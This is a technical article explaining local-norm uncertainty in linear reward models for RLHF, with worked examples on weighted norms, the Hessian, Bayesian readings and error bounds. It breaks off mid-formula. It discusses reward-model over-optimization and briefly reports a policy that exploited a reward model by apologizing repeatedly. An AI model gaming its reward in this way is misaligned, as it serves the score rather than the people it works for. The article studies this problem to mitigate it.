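# Local-norm uncertainty in linear reward models: what it measures, what it guarantees, and why it is hard to compute

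## How a reward model is fitted to comparisons, and where its errors come from

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score, which should be higher for responses people prefer. Developers fit the reward model to human judgements, then train a language model to produce responses that score well. The scores are estimates, and they are more accurate for some responses than for others. For reward models that are linear in a known list of features, local-norm uncertainty measures how far the estimated difference between two responses' scores could be from the true difference, given the comparisons people have made so far.

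### From comparisons to a trained policy

Reward models are used mostly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF starts with a language model that developers have already trained on text and, usually, on demonstrations of good answers. Labelers see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one, and developers fit a reward model to those choices. The developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher with the reward model. In this last step, the language model is called the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

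Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human judgements. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The person comparing the answers preferred the second, and that choice is one data point.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, an early example from OpenAI that many later projects copied. About 40 contractors labeled the data. They ranked four to nine responses at once to save time, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts. In the final step, the developers subtracted a penalty from the score whenever the policy moved away from its starting point, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL)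 divergence. This divergence is zero when two policies give every response the same probability and grows as those probabilities differ more.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Fitting needs an assumption about how scores turn into choices. Write x for the prompt, y and y′ for two responses, and r(x,y) for the score. The Bradley–Terry model is

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

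The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.368), about 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 5 gives 0.993. The reward gap is therefore the logarithm of the odds that a person picks y.

Bradley and Terry published the model in 1952, with a separate strength for each item. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes two later steps that led to its current use. Springall made the strength a linear combination of features in 1973, and Bockenholt treated the model as a special case of logistic regression in 1988.

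The Bradley–Terry assumption restricts which preferences the model can fit. Suppose people prefer A to B with log odds of 1, and B to C with log odds of 1. The model then implies log odds of 2 for A over C, which means people choose A 88% of the time. If they actually choose it only 60% of the time, no set of scores reproduces all three choice rates. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that exact scores exist only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. Practitioners fit the model even when this condition fails, and the fitted scores can then reverse the ranking that people would give on reflection. The scores can still be wrong when the condition holds. For example, a consistent habit of picking the more concise answer fits a Bradley–Terry score perfectly, so the fitted reward includes that habit.

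### A linear score and its maximum likelihood fit

The linear reward model is r(x,y) = θᵀφ(x,y). The feature vector φ(x,y) is a list of d numbers that describes the prompt x and response y, θ is a list of d weights, and θᵀφ is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. The features usually come from a language model. Developers replace the model's last layer, which turns internal numbers into next-word probabilities, with a new layer that has a single output. The features are the numbers this new layer receives, and θ is its weights. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, d is 768 for the smallest GPT-2 and 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA.

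Holding φ fixed is a simplification. In InstructGPT, φ could keep changing while the reward model trained, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) note in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They fix φ to make the theory tractable, and they also assume that some true weight vector θ* exactly reproduces the reward behind people's choices. Most guarantees for local-norm uncertainty need both assumptions.

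Write z = φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′) for the feature difference. The reward gap is then θᵀz. If y is always the response that the person preferred, the model gives the i-th observed choice a probability of σ(θᵀzᵢ), and the log-likelihood of all the choices is

ℓ(θ) = Σᵢ log σ(θᵀzᵢ).

The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), θ̂, is the θ that makes this sum largest. This is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences.

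The estimate θ̂ does not show how much data supports it. Suppose a model has one feature, and each of 100 comparisons is between two responses that differ by one unit of it. If people choose the response with more of the feature 73 times, the likelihood is largest where σ(θ) = 0.73, so θ̂ is about 0.99. With 7,300 such choices in 10,000 comparisons, θ̂ would be the same but far more trustworthy. If there were only three comparisons, and people chose the response with more of the feature each time, the likelihood would keep rising as θ grew, so no finite θ would maximize it. This is one reason to cap the length of θ at some bound B, as Zhu and colleagues do, or to add a penalty on large weights.

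With many features, software approaches the maximum of ℓ by following its gradient, Σᵢ (1 − σ(θᵀzᵢ)) zᵢ. Each comparison moves θ in the direction of its own zᵢ, and moves it further when the current weights gave the observed choice a low probability. θ does not move in any direction perpendicular to every zᵢ.

### Why comparisons reveal only gaps

Each term of ℓ depends on the reward only through a reward gap, so adding a constant such as 10 to all scores changes no probability. If labelers only compare responses to the same prompt, the constant can even differ between prompts. The zero point is therefore a convention. The InstructGPT paper, for example, shifts its scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations average 0.

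In the linear model, comparing two responses gives information about the weights only along the difference between their feature vectors. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two responses to one prompt have feature vectors (1,1) and (1,0), so the difference is (0,1). However many times people compare these two responses, the data give information only about the second weight, θ₂. They never determine the first response's score, θ₁ + θ₂, but the gap between the two scores is θ₂, which can be estimated as precisely as we like with enough comparisons. Uncertainty must therefore be measured for differences between responses, because a measure for single responses could be very large even when the data support a clear choice between them.

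What the data can determine also depends on which items people compared. For a fixed list of items, *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) gives the classical condition. Once one linear constraint fixes the zero point, the strengths are identifiable if the graph of comparisons is connected, meaning that a chain of compared pairs links any two items. In RLHF, prompts and responses are mostly unique, so shared features have to link them. *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that scores are meaningfully comparable only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. For example, if labelers compared poems only with poems, the comparisons don't determine the offset between poems and program code.

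### Too little data and random answers

People disagree about responses, and one person may not answer the same way twice. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair had the same reward gap and labelers chose independently, this rate would mean that each labeler picked the better response with probability 0.84, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.6. A reward model with perfect weights would still mispredict 16% of individual choices. More data does not reduce this randomness, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. Local-norm uncertainty concerns epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance of θ* that comes from having too few comparisons in some direction and shrinks as comparisons are added.

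The Bradley–Terry model separates the two neatly. As *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, points out, all the randomness sits in the coin flip that produces the label. The reward itself is a fixed number, so any uncertainty about it is epistemic. (Some researchers instead give the reward a random component of its own, and then this no longer holds.)

Predictions about the next label mix the two kinds of uncertainty, but they can be separated using entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. *AERO* (2026), a method for deciding which comparisons to send to labelers, uses the standard decomposition, in which total entropy equals the average entropy under each plausible model plus a remainder that reflects disagreement between the models. Suppose two models with different weight vectors are equally plausible. If both predict a probability of 0.5, the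 total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric, and a new label would not help to tell them apart. If one predicts 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average prediction is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit. But the entropy under each model is only 0.08 bits, so the other 0.92 bits come from disagreement, and a single label would nearly settle which of the two models is right.

Epistemic uncertainty arises easily in practice. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten independently trained reward models with identical configurations gave different scores to the same prompt and response. If the models' zero points were not aligned, the raw scores overstate the disagreement. Variation in the score difference between two responses to the same prompt would be better evidence, because that difference doesn't depend on the zero point.

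A third kind of error arises when the model itself is wrong. The true reward may not be linear in φ, or the labels may reflect a bias, such as a preference for concise answers. Collecting more comparisons of the same sort does not remove these errors, and the local norm does not measure them.

### Over-optimization

Errors in the score would do limited harm if the policy kept producing responses like the ones people compared, but training moves it away from them. Suppose a thousand responses are equally good, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An optimizer picks the response with the highest score, which has an expected error of about 3.2. As Liu and colleagues stress, it is therefore more important to check the error on the responses the optimizer ends up choosing than the average accuracy over the training data.

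Over-optimization means that, past some point, a higher reward-model score goes with a lower true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gave the first careful measurement of it. Because human labels are expensive, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model to label 100,000 comparisons and fitted smaller reward models to them. They then optimized against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. Under best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the gold reward followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants for a given reward model. It rises to a peak at d = α/(2β) and then falls. The researchers chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. More comparisons gave a higher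 gold score and less over-optimization, though below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance.

Gao and colleagues show that if the reward model's errors were independent, normally distributed noise of constant size, true reward would keep rising with the score, only more slowly, so such noise cannot explain the fall in true reward. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) attribute the fall to limited data. A finite dataset cannot cover the whole space of prompts and responses, and the score is unreliable outside the part it covers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a crude example, in which the reward model had come to give high scores to responses that contained apologies, the policy kept apologizing, and training collapsed.

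Collecting more comparisons improves true reward only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives and tests a rule by which the achievable gain in true reward grows like √min(log M, K), for M comparisons and a KL budget of K. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the range of the experiments, √log M rises by only 40%. The same curve still fitted well when Bradley–Terry randomness reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The theory covers pairs chosen without any knowledge of the rewards, so it does not establish how much choosing comparisons deliberately could improve the results. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that refitting the reward model to fresh feedback during training also slows over-optimization, with gains that shrink from round to round.

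The KL penalty is the usual safeguard. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, it acted like early stopping and did not increase the gold reward reached at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. The penalty is also crude, since it measures distance from the starting policy and does not depend on which responses people compared.

### Weighted norms

Measuring distance from the comparisons themselves requires a weighted norm. The ordinary length of a vector a = (a₁, a₂) is √(a₁² + a₂²), or √(aᵀa). A weighted norm puts a symmetric matrix M between aᵀ and a: ‖a‖_M = √(aᵀMa). The matrix is positive definite if aᵀMa > 0 for every nonzero vector a, so every such vector has a positive length.

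Let M be the 2×2 matrix with 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The weighted length of (a₁, a₂) is then √(9a₁² + a₂²), so a unit step to the right has length 3 and a unit step up has length 1. Under the ordinary length, the points at distance 1 from the origin form a circle. Under M, they form an ellipse that reaches 1 up and down but only ⅓ to each side. The inverse matrix M⁻¹ has 1/9 and 1 on its diagonal, so its ellipse reaches 1 up and down and 3 to each side, and a unit step to the right has length ⅓. Nonzero entries off the diagonal tilt the ellipse.

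In the example with feature vectors (1,1) and (1,0), a single comparison gives the matrix zzᵀ, with 0 and 1 on its diagonal. This matrix is not positive definite, because a step to the right has length zero. The ellipse therefore becomes an infinite horizontal strip, and the matrix has no inverse. Adding a small positive number λ to both diagonal entries makes the matrix positive definite and invertible. Under the inverse, the step to the right has length 1/√λ, which is large when λ is small. Local-norm uncertainty is the length of a feature difference z under the inverse of M, where M is built from all past comparisons. M is either the matrix V or a variant H that weights each comparison by how uncertain its outcome was.

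## The local norm difference: definition and a worked example

Suppose labelers have already compared many pairs of responses, and zᵢ is the feature difference of the i-th pair. For a new pair with feature difference z, the local norm difference is

√(zᵀV⁻¹z), with V = λI + Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ.

Here, I is the identity matrix, λ is a positive number, and V is the data matrix. A second version, √(zᵀH⁻¹z), uses the Hessian H, the weighted variant of V. Either score is large when past comparisons give little information about the reward gap between the two new responses.

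### What the data matrix contains

For any unit vector u, uᵀVu = λ + Σᵢ (uᵀzᵢ)². A comparison between responses that differ by two units along u adds 4 to this total, and a comparison between responses that are equal along u adds nothing. V therefore measures how well the comparisons cover each direction. Inverting V gives well-covered directions a small norm and poorly covered ones a large norm. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) similarly give the intuition in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* that the estimate becomes more accurate along a direction as more comparisons explore it.

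V doesn't depend on the labels. If a labeler had picked the other response, zᵢ would change sign and zᵢzᵢᵀ would stay the same. A developer can therefore compute V before anyone has answered, which helps in deciding what to ask. But V would also be the same if the labelers had clicked at random. A low score means that people answered many relevant questions, but their answers may still have been unreliable.

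The term λI, which keeps V invertible, has the same effect as adding λ comparisons of unit length along each feature. It caps the score of any z of length 1 at 1/√λ. With λ = 1 the cap is 1, and with λ = 0.01 it is 10. Zhu and colleagues point out that λ can be zero if V is invertible without it, or if the allowed weight vectors have no component in directions the comparisons don't cover.

A sensible λ also depends on the units of the features. With λ = 0, multiplying one feature by 10 changes no score, because the changes in z and V cancel. With a positive λ they do not quite cancel, because the data's contribution to V for that feature grows a hundredfold while λ stays the same.

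### Three pairs of responses

In this example, a reward model has two features, the amount of detail in a response and the amount of humor. Labelers made 99 comparisons between responses that differ by one unit of detail and have equal humor, so zᵢ = (1, 0). They made only 3 comparisons between responses that differ by one unit of humor and have equal detail, so zᵢ = (0, 1). With λ = 1, V is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 + 99 = 100 and 1 + 3 = 4.

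Now take three new pairs, each with a feature difference of length 1:

- If the responses differ only in detail, z = (1, 0) and the score is √(1/100) = 0.10.
- If they differ only in humor, z = (0, 1) and the score is √(1/4) = 0.50.
- If they differ in both, with z = (0.6, 0.8), the score is √(0.36/100 + 0.64/4) = √0.1636, about 0.40.

These three differences have the same ordinary length, but in the V⁻¹ norm the humor pair is five times as uncertain as the detail pair. Nearly all the uncertainty about the mixed pair comes from humor (0.16 of the 0.1636).

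One more humor comparison raises the humor entry in V from 4 to 5 and lowers the humor score from 0.50 to 0.45. One more detail comparison instead leaves the humor score at 0.50 and barely lowers the detail score, from 0.100 to 0.0995. In general, a comparison along z takes its squared score from s² to s²/(1 + s²), so a new comparison lowers the score most where it is high. Even there, progress slows quickly. Halving the humor score from 0.50 to 0.25 takes 12 more humor comparisons, because the entry in V has to rise from 4 to 16.

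### Weighting each comparison

V counts every comparison at full weight, whatever the reward gap between the two responses was. Suppose the true gap for one unit of detail is 4. People then choose the more detailed response 98% of the time, and each further choice of this kind is close to a foregone conclusion. The Hessian matrix corrects for this:

H = λI + Σᵢ σ′(zᵢᵀθ) zᵢzᵢᵀ, with σ′(t) = σ(t)(1 − σ(t)).

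The weight σ′ is the slope of the logistic function and also the variance of the label, if we code one choice as 1 and the other as 0. σ′ equals 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4.

In the example, suppose the gap for one unit of humor is 0, so people split evenly. The 99 detail comparisons contribute 99 × 0.01766 = 1.75 to H, and the 3 humor comparisons contribute 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. With λ = 1, the diagonal entries of H are 2.75 and 1.75. The scores become 1/√2.75, about 0.60, for detail and 1/√1.75, about 0.76, for humor.

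| New pair differs in | z | V | V after one more humor comparison | V after one more detail comparison | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| detail | (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| humor | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| both | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

So 99 comparisons at a gap of 4 provide about as much information as 7 comparisons at a gap of 0. The 99 nearly unanimous answers are overwhelming evidence that people like detail, but weak evidence about how much they like it. We would expect 1.8 of the 99 choices to go to the less detailed response at a gap of 4, and 0.7 at a gap of 5, so one or two careless choices could account for the difference. The H score measures uncertainty about the size of the gap. With an estimated gap of 4, a score of 0.60 leaves little doubt that the true gap is positive.

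V and H can rank the pairs differently by uncertainty. If the detail gap were 5, the H score for detail would rise to 0.78, above the 0.76 for humor, even though labelers have made 33 times as many detail comparisons.

The two scores bound each other. Let κ, the nonlinearity constant, be the largest value of 1/σ′ over the reward gaps the model allows. Every weight in H then lies between 1/κ and 1/4, so the H score is at least the V score and at most √κ times it. If the largest allowed gap is 4, κ is about 57 and √κ is about 7.5. In the example, switching from V to H multiplies the detail score by 6.0 but the humor score by only 1.5, so no single factor converts V scores into H scores.

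λ also matters more in H than in V. It makes up 1% of the detail entry in V and 36% of the same entry in H. The values of λ that appear in proofs can be much larger still. For the guarantee of Li and colleagues, λ has to be 84√2·η·(dL² + BL³), where L bounds the length of a feature vector, B bounds the length of θ, and η is a step size that also depends on B and L. Their experiments use d = 4,096 features from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, and 30,000 comparisons when the dataset is fixed. With B = L = 1, the formula gives λ of about 1.1 million, while 30,000 comparisons can add at most 30,000 to H in any direction. All differences of equal length would then have the same score to within about 1.3%, and the score would be useless for telling pairs apart. Anyone who wants to use it that way has to choose λ by other means. *RewardUQ*, for instance, searches over regularization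 settings and keeps the ones that do best on held-out comparisons.

The weights in H depend on θ. Nobody knows the true θ*, so developers use an estimate, and an error in the estimate causes an error in the weights. If the estimated detail gap were 3 instead of 4, each detail comparison would count for 2.6 times as much. Each new estimate also changes every weight in the sum, so H takes more computation than V to keep up to date. Li and colleagues avoid the recalculation by computing each comparison's weight once, using the estimate they reach just after processing that comparison. Their H therefore sums terms evaluated at many different values of θ.

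### Where "local" comes from

The name comes from convex optimization, the study of minimizing bowl-shaped functions. Fitting θ with a penalty on large weights means minimizing

f(θ) = −ℓ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

The Hessian of a function is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how sharply the function curves in each direction. Differentiating the gradient of −ℓ gives σ′(zᵢᵀθ)zᵢzᵢᵀ for each comparison, and the penalty adds λI, so the total is H.

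*Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time* (2016) defines the local norm around a point as the norm induced by the Hessian at that point. It is local because the Hessian changes from point to point, and so does the length of a given step. Moving θ by one unit is a longer step in this norm where f curves sharply than where f is nearly flat.

The local norm uses the Hessian, but the uncertainty score uses its inverse. *A Newton Frank-Wolfe Method for Constrained Self-Concordant Minimization* (2020) defines both and calls the inverse version the dual norm. The local norm measures steps in the weights, and the dual norm measures the vectors that multiply the weights, such as z. The dual norm of z is the largest value of zᵀu over steps u of local norm at most 1. This is the most that the reward gap can change while θ stays inside an ellipsoid around its current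 value, called the Dikin ellipsoid. If we use V in the example, the ellipse extends 0.1 along the detail weight and 0.5 along the humor weight, and these are the two scores. Once we know how large the ellipsoid must be for us to be confident that it contains θ*, we can give a guarantee on the reward error.

This description is only useful if the curvature stays roughly constant inside the ellipsoid. Optimization theory usually ensures this by assuming the function is self-concordant, which limits how fast the Hessian can change relative to its own size. *Self-concordant analysis for logistic regression* (2009) notes that machine learning researchers had used such functions for bandit problems and online learning, but not directly for estimates like the MLE. For the logistic function, the slope of log σ′(t) is 1 − 2σ(t), which lies between −1 and 1, so shifting a reward gap by 0.1 changes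 its weight by at most about 10.5%. Shifting it by 3 could change the weight by a factor of up to about 20, in which case the curvature at the starting point would be a poor approximation.

V is hardly local by this definition, since it is the same at every θ. It is the Hessian of a different problem, in which labelers report the reward gap as a number and we fit θ by least squares. Li and colleagues still call V and H "two kinds of local norm", and this looser usage is convenient because the two serve the same purpose.

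### Other names for the same quantity

Most of the other names refer to the ellipse. Exploration researchers call the score an elliptical bonus, because they add it to an agent's reward to encourage the agent to try unfamiliar things. *CIG* (2026) describes an example called E3B, which compares each new state with the states the agent has already visited in the same episode. The bonus is high when the new state's features point in a direction that the earlier states haven't covered. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to text, using the average of the language model's last-layer activations over a response's tokens as the feature vector. Both methods score single items, so they measure how novel an item is, not how uncertain a reward gap is. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) scores pairs of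 responses and calls the result an elliptical UCB (upper confidence bound) radius.

"Elliptical potential" is more common in proofs. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term for the scores of a sequence of vectors under the matrix built from those vectors. The elliptical potential lemma limits the sum of the squared scores. If we score each comparison just before adding it to V and cap each squared score at 1, the sum over T comparisons is at most 2d log(1 + TL²/(dλ)), where L now bounds the length of each z. For the 102 comparisons in the example, this limit is 15.8 and the actual sum is 7.0. The limit grows only with the logarithm of T, so high scores eventually become rare, and most new comparisons lie in directions that earlier ones already cover. *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited* (2020) extends the lemma to other powers of V⁻¹ and cites a proof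 that the usual bound on the sum of the unsquared scores is tight, even with a single feature.

The score also resembles the Mahalanobis distance, which statisticians use to measure how unusual a point is relative to a dataset. That distance has the same form, but with the covariance matrix of the data in place of V. Because a covariance matrix is an average and V is a sum, repeating every comparison in the dataset once leaves the Mahalanobis distance of a new pair unchanged but reduces its local norm difference by a factor of about √2. The sum is the right choice here because a measure of what we still don't know should shrink as data come in.

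### Why the difference, and not each response

Replacing z in the formula with the feature vector of a single response can give a badly misleading result. In the example from Zhu and colleagues, the two responses have feature vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0). After one comparison between them, V has λ and 1 + λ on its diagonal. The local norm of the first response's vector is then √(1/λ + 1/(1 + λ)), which grows without limit as λ shrinks. The local norm of the difference (0, 1) is 1/√(1 + λ), which never exceeds 1. With λ = 0.01, the two norms are 10.05 and 0.995.

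The large number is correct, but nearly all of it comes from the undetermined first weight, whose effect is the same for both responses and cancels when we subtract.

Sometimes we do need a number for a single response, or for a policy's average features. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract a fixed reference vector v from every feature vector before measuring its length. This shifts every score by the same constant, so the best policy stays the same, but it can greatly reduce the uncertainty. In the example, taking v = (1, 0) reduces the first response's length from 10.05 to 0.995. As a rule of thumb, they suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

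The case where responses share no features makes the same point. Suppose each response has its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all the others. As Zhu and colleagues observe, the sum of zᵢzᵢᵀ is then the Laplacian of the comparison graph, the standard matrix that describes which items are connected. With λ = 0, a single response's uncertainty is infinite, but the uncertainty of a difference is finite as long as a chain of comparisons connects the two responses. The Laplacian also describes electrical circuits, and the squared score of a pair equals the resistance between two points of a circuit in which every comparison is a one-ohm resistor. If labelers compare A with B ten times and B with C ten times, but never compare A with C directly, the resistance is 0.1 between A and B and 0.2 between A and C. The scores are the square roots, 0.32 and 0.45, so the difference between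 A and C is somewhat more uncertain than the difference between A and B.

It is tempting to measure each response separately and add the two uncertainties. The triangle inequality, which holds for any norm, tells us how this goes wrong. Write φ and φ′ for the two feature vectors, and M for either V or H. Then

‖φ − φ′‖ ≤ ‖φ‖ + ‖φ′‖, with all lengths measured under M⁻¹.

So the sum can overstate the uncertainty of the gap but never understate it. With λ = 0.01 in the two-response example, the sum is 10.05 + 10.00 = 20.05, about twenty times the correct value. The two are equal only if one feature vector is zero or the vectors point in exactly opposite directions. Two answers to the same prompt usually have a lot in common, so their feature vectors are more likely to point in similar directions, which can make the overstatement large.

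*RewardUQ* gives each response its own interval, the score plus or minus β times the response's uncertainty, where β is a scaling factor. To find the highest plausible probability that people prefer one response, it subtracts the bottom of the other response's interval from the top of that response's interval. This adds the two uncertainties, which can overstate the uncertainty in the score difference. It also counts a prediction as confident only when the intervals do not overlap, so some pairs that the comparisons settle will count as unconfident. Its calibration measure does not detect this, because it penalizes bounds that exclude the observed preference frequency but not bounds that are too wide. Lowering β would not correct the overstatement, because it would narrow all the intervals by the same factor, while the overstatement varies from pair to pair.

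### The score as a standard deviation

With λ = 0 and plenty of data, the H score is approximately the standard error of the estimated reward gap, which is how much the estimate would typically vary if labelers answered all the questions again. Liu and colleagues treat preference learning as a regression on feature differences, so they can use standard methods to put confidence intervals around reward gaps. In the earlier example with one feature and 73 choices out of 100, H is 100 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 19.7, so the standard error is 0.23. With 7,300 choices out of 10,000, the standard error falls to 0.023.

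In the Bayesian reading, each weight has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ before we see any comparisons. The logarithm of the posterior, which is the distribution of θ given the data, is then ℓ(θ) − (λ/2)‖θ‖² plus a constant. The Laplace approximation replaces this function with a quadratic that has the same peak and the same curvature there, which gives a normal distribution centered on the peak with covariance H⁻¹. Under this approximate posterior, the reward gap zᵀθ has variance zᵀH⁻¹z, so the local norm difference is the gap's standard deviation. In the example, the standard deviation of the humor gap is 1 before any comparisons and 0.76 after three.

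V⁻¹ would be the posterior covariance if labelers reported the gap itself, with random errors of variance 1. A choice between two responses provides at most a quarter as much information, reached when the gap is 0. The V score is therefore too small to serve as a standard deviation, although it can still rank pairs. *RewardUQ* describes the Bayesian method with H but leaves out the weights to save computation, so the uncertainties it reports come from V.

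On this reading, setting λ = 1 expresses a strong belief about people's preferences, because it puts a gap of 4 for one unit of detail four standard deviations from the prior mean. Even if all 99 labelers had chosen the more detailed response, the posterior would peak at a gap of only 3.35. No set of answers could therefore produce an estimate of 4, so the gap of 4 in the example has to be the true gap. A λ closer to 1/16 would suit someone who expects gaps of around 4.

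We can also check the Laplace approximation in this case, because with one weight we can compute the exact posterior. After 99 unanimous choices, the approximation gives a standard deviation of 0.49 around 3.35. Two standard deviations from the peak, a normal distribution falls to 14% of its peak height on either side. The exact posterior falls to 20% of its peak height on the high side and 8% on the low side. Unanimous answers are consistent with a gap much larger than the estimate, and a symmetric distribution gives too little weight to that possibility.

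Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, apply the Laplace approximation to an already trained reward model. They keep the language model frozen and treat only the small scoring layer on top of it as uncertain. That layer has about 512 parameters, so H has about 262,000 entries, and an ordinary computer can invert it in well under a second.

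## From the local norm to a bound on the reward error

The H score only approximates the standard deviation of an estimated reward gap. A guarantee requires a confidence radius β such that, with a stated probability, the error in every estimated reward gap is at most β times the local norm difference.

### The central inequality

Write Δ = θ̂ − θ* for the error in the weights. The error in the estimated gap for a pair with feature difference z is then zᵀΔ. For any positive definite matrix M,

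|zᵀΔ| ≤ ‖Δ‖_M · ‖z‖_{M⁻¹}.

Let M^½ be a symmetric matrix whose square is M. Then zᵀΔ is the inner product of M^−½z and M^½Δ, whose lengths are ‖z‖_{M⁻¹} and ‖Δ‖_M. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, zᵀΔ is at most the product of these lengths. The two sides are equal when Δ points along M⁻¹z, so improving the inequality requires some information about the direction of the error.

Xiong and colleagues interpret the case M = V by expanding the definition, which gives ‖Δ‖²_V = λ‖Δ‖² + Σ(zᵢᵀΔ)². This is the total squared error on the pairs people have already compared, plus a small penalty, so the local norm difference limits how much larger the error on a new pair can be than the error on the old ones.

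In the example with detail and humor, V has 100 and 4 on its diagonal. Suppose the estimated weights are too high by 0.1 for detail and 0.5 for humor. Then ‖Δ‖_V = √(100 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.25) = 1.41. For the mixed pair z = (0.6, 0.8), the actual error is 0.46 and the bound is 1.41 × 0.40 = 0.57.

A bound on ‖Δ‖_V covers every z at once, which matters because an optimizer picks responses only after developers have fitted the reward model. But it is much looser than a bound for a single pair. Under the normal approximation, the error for one pair chosen in advance stays within 1.96 times its H score 95% of the time. Covering all pairs at once with the same confidence requires a multiplier of about √d, and for d = 4,096 the multiplier is 65.

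### Bounding the error in the weights

Zhu and colleagues bound ‖Δ‖_V when the comparisons are fixed in advance. They divide their matrix by n. In the notation with sums, their result is that with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖Δ‖_V ≤ C√(κ²(d + log(1/δ)) + λB²),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem. The proof compares the curvature of the likelihood with the noise in its gradient.

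Suppose the order of the two responses in each pair is fixed before the labeler chooses between them. Let yᵢ be 1 if the labeler picks the first and 0 otherwise, and let εᵢ = yᵢ − σ(zᵢᵀθ*) be the part of the answer that the true weights θ* don't predict. The gradient of the log-likelihood at θ* is g = Σ εᵢzᵢ.

The function −ℓ curves upward in every direction that the comparisons cover. Each σ′ is at least 1/κ, so −ℓ(θ̂) lies above the tangent at θ* by at least (1/2κ)Σ(zᵢᵀΔ)². But θ̂ maximizes the likelihood, so −ℓ(θ̂) can't be larger than −ℓ(θ*). The slope at θ* must make up the difference:

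(1/2κ) Σ(zᵢᵀΔ)² ≤ gᵀΔ ≤ ‖g‖_{V⁻¹} · ‖Δ‖_V.

The last step uses Cauchy–Schwarz again. The gradient at the true weights is nonzero because people answer randomly. If it were zero, θ̂ would be exactly right on every compared pair.

So how large is g? Each εᵢ has mean zero and variance at most 1/4, which makes the expected value of ‖g‖²_{V⁻¹} at most ¼Σ zᵢᵀV⁻¹zᵢ. This sum never exceeds d, however many comparisons there are. In the example it is 99/100 + 3/4 = 1.74, and d is 2. A concentration inequality, which limits how far a random quantity strays from its average, then gives ‖g‖²_{V⁻¹} ≤ C₁(d + log(1/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. Since θ̂ and θ* both have length at most B, ‖Δ‖ is at most 2B, and solving the quadratic inequality gives

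‖Δ‖_V ≤ 2κ‖g‖_{V⁻¹} + 2B√λ.

Up to constants, this is the stated result.

| Assumption | What the proof needs it for |
|---|---|
| The reward is linear in known features | The curvature has the form Σσ′zzᵀ, and V doesn't depend on θ |
| θ* has length at most B | θ̂ is at least as likely as θ*, κ is finite, and ‖Δ‖ ≤ 2B |
| Every labeler follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same θ* | Each εᵢ has mean zero |
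| Labels are independent, and nobody chose a comparison in light of earlier answers | The concentration inequality applies |

Pairs taken from the same ranking are not independent. A labeler who ranks nine responses produces 36 pairs, all from a single judgement. Zhu and colleagues prove a similar bound for a reward model fit to such pairs, where n is the number of rankings, not pairs. A developer who adds all 36 pairs to V would therefore need a radius six times as large to get the same guarantee.

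The guarantee can also be too weak to use. In the example, if the allowed weights have length up to B = 4, λ = 1, and comparisons have unit length, then κ is 57 and, with explicit constants, the radius at 95% confidence is about 211. The error bound is 21 for the detail pair and 106 for the humor pair. But the assumption on B alone keeps the true and estimated gaps between −4 and 4, so the error can't exceed 8. Reducing the detail pair's bound to 1 would take about 45,000 detail comparisons, while under the normal approximation about 230 would reduce two standard deviations of the error to 1. Most of this difference comes from κ.

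### How large κ is

κ is one over the variance of the label in the most lopsided comparison the model allows. If people choose the better response 99% of the time in that comparison, κ is 1/(0.99 × 0.01), about 101. At 99.9% it is about 1,001.

In terms of the assumptions, let B bound the length of θ and L the length of each feature vector. Every score then lies between −BL and BL, and a gap between two scores can reach 2BL. This gives

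κ = 2 + e^(2BL) + e^(−2BL),

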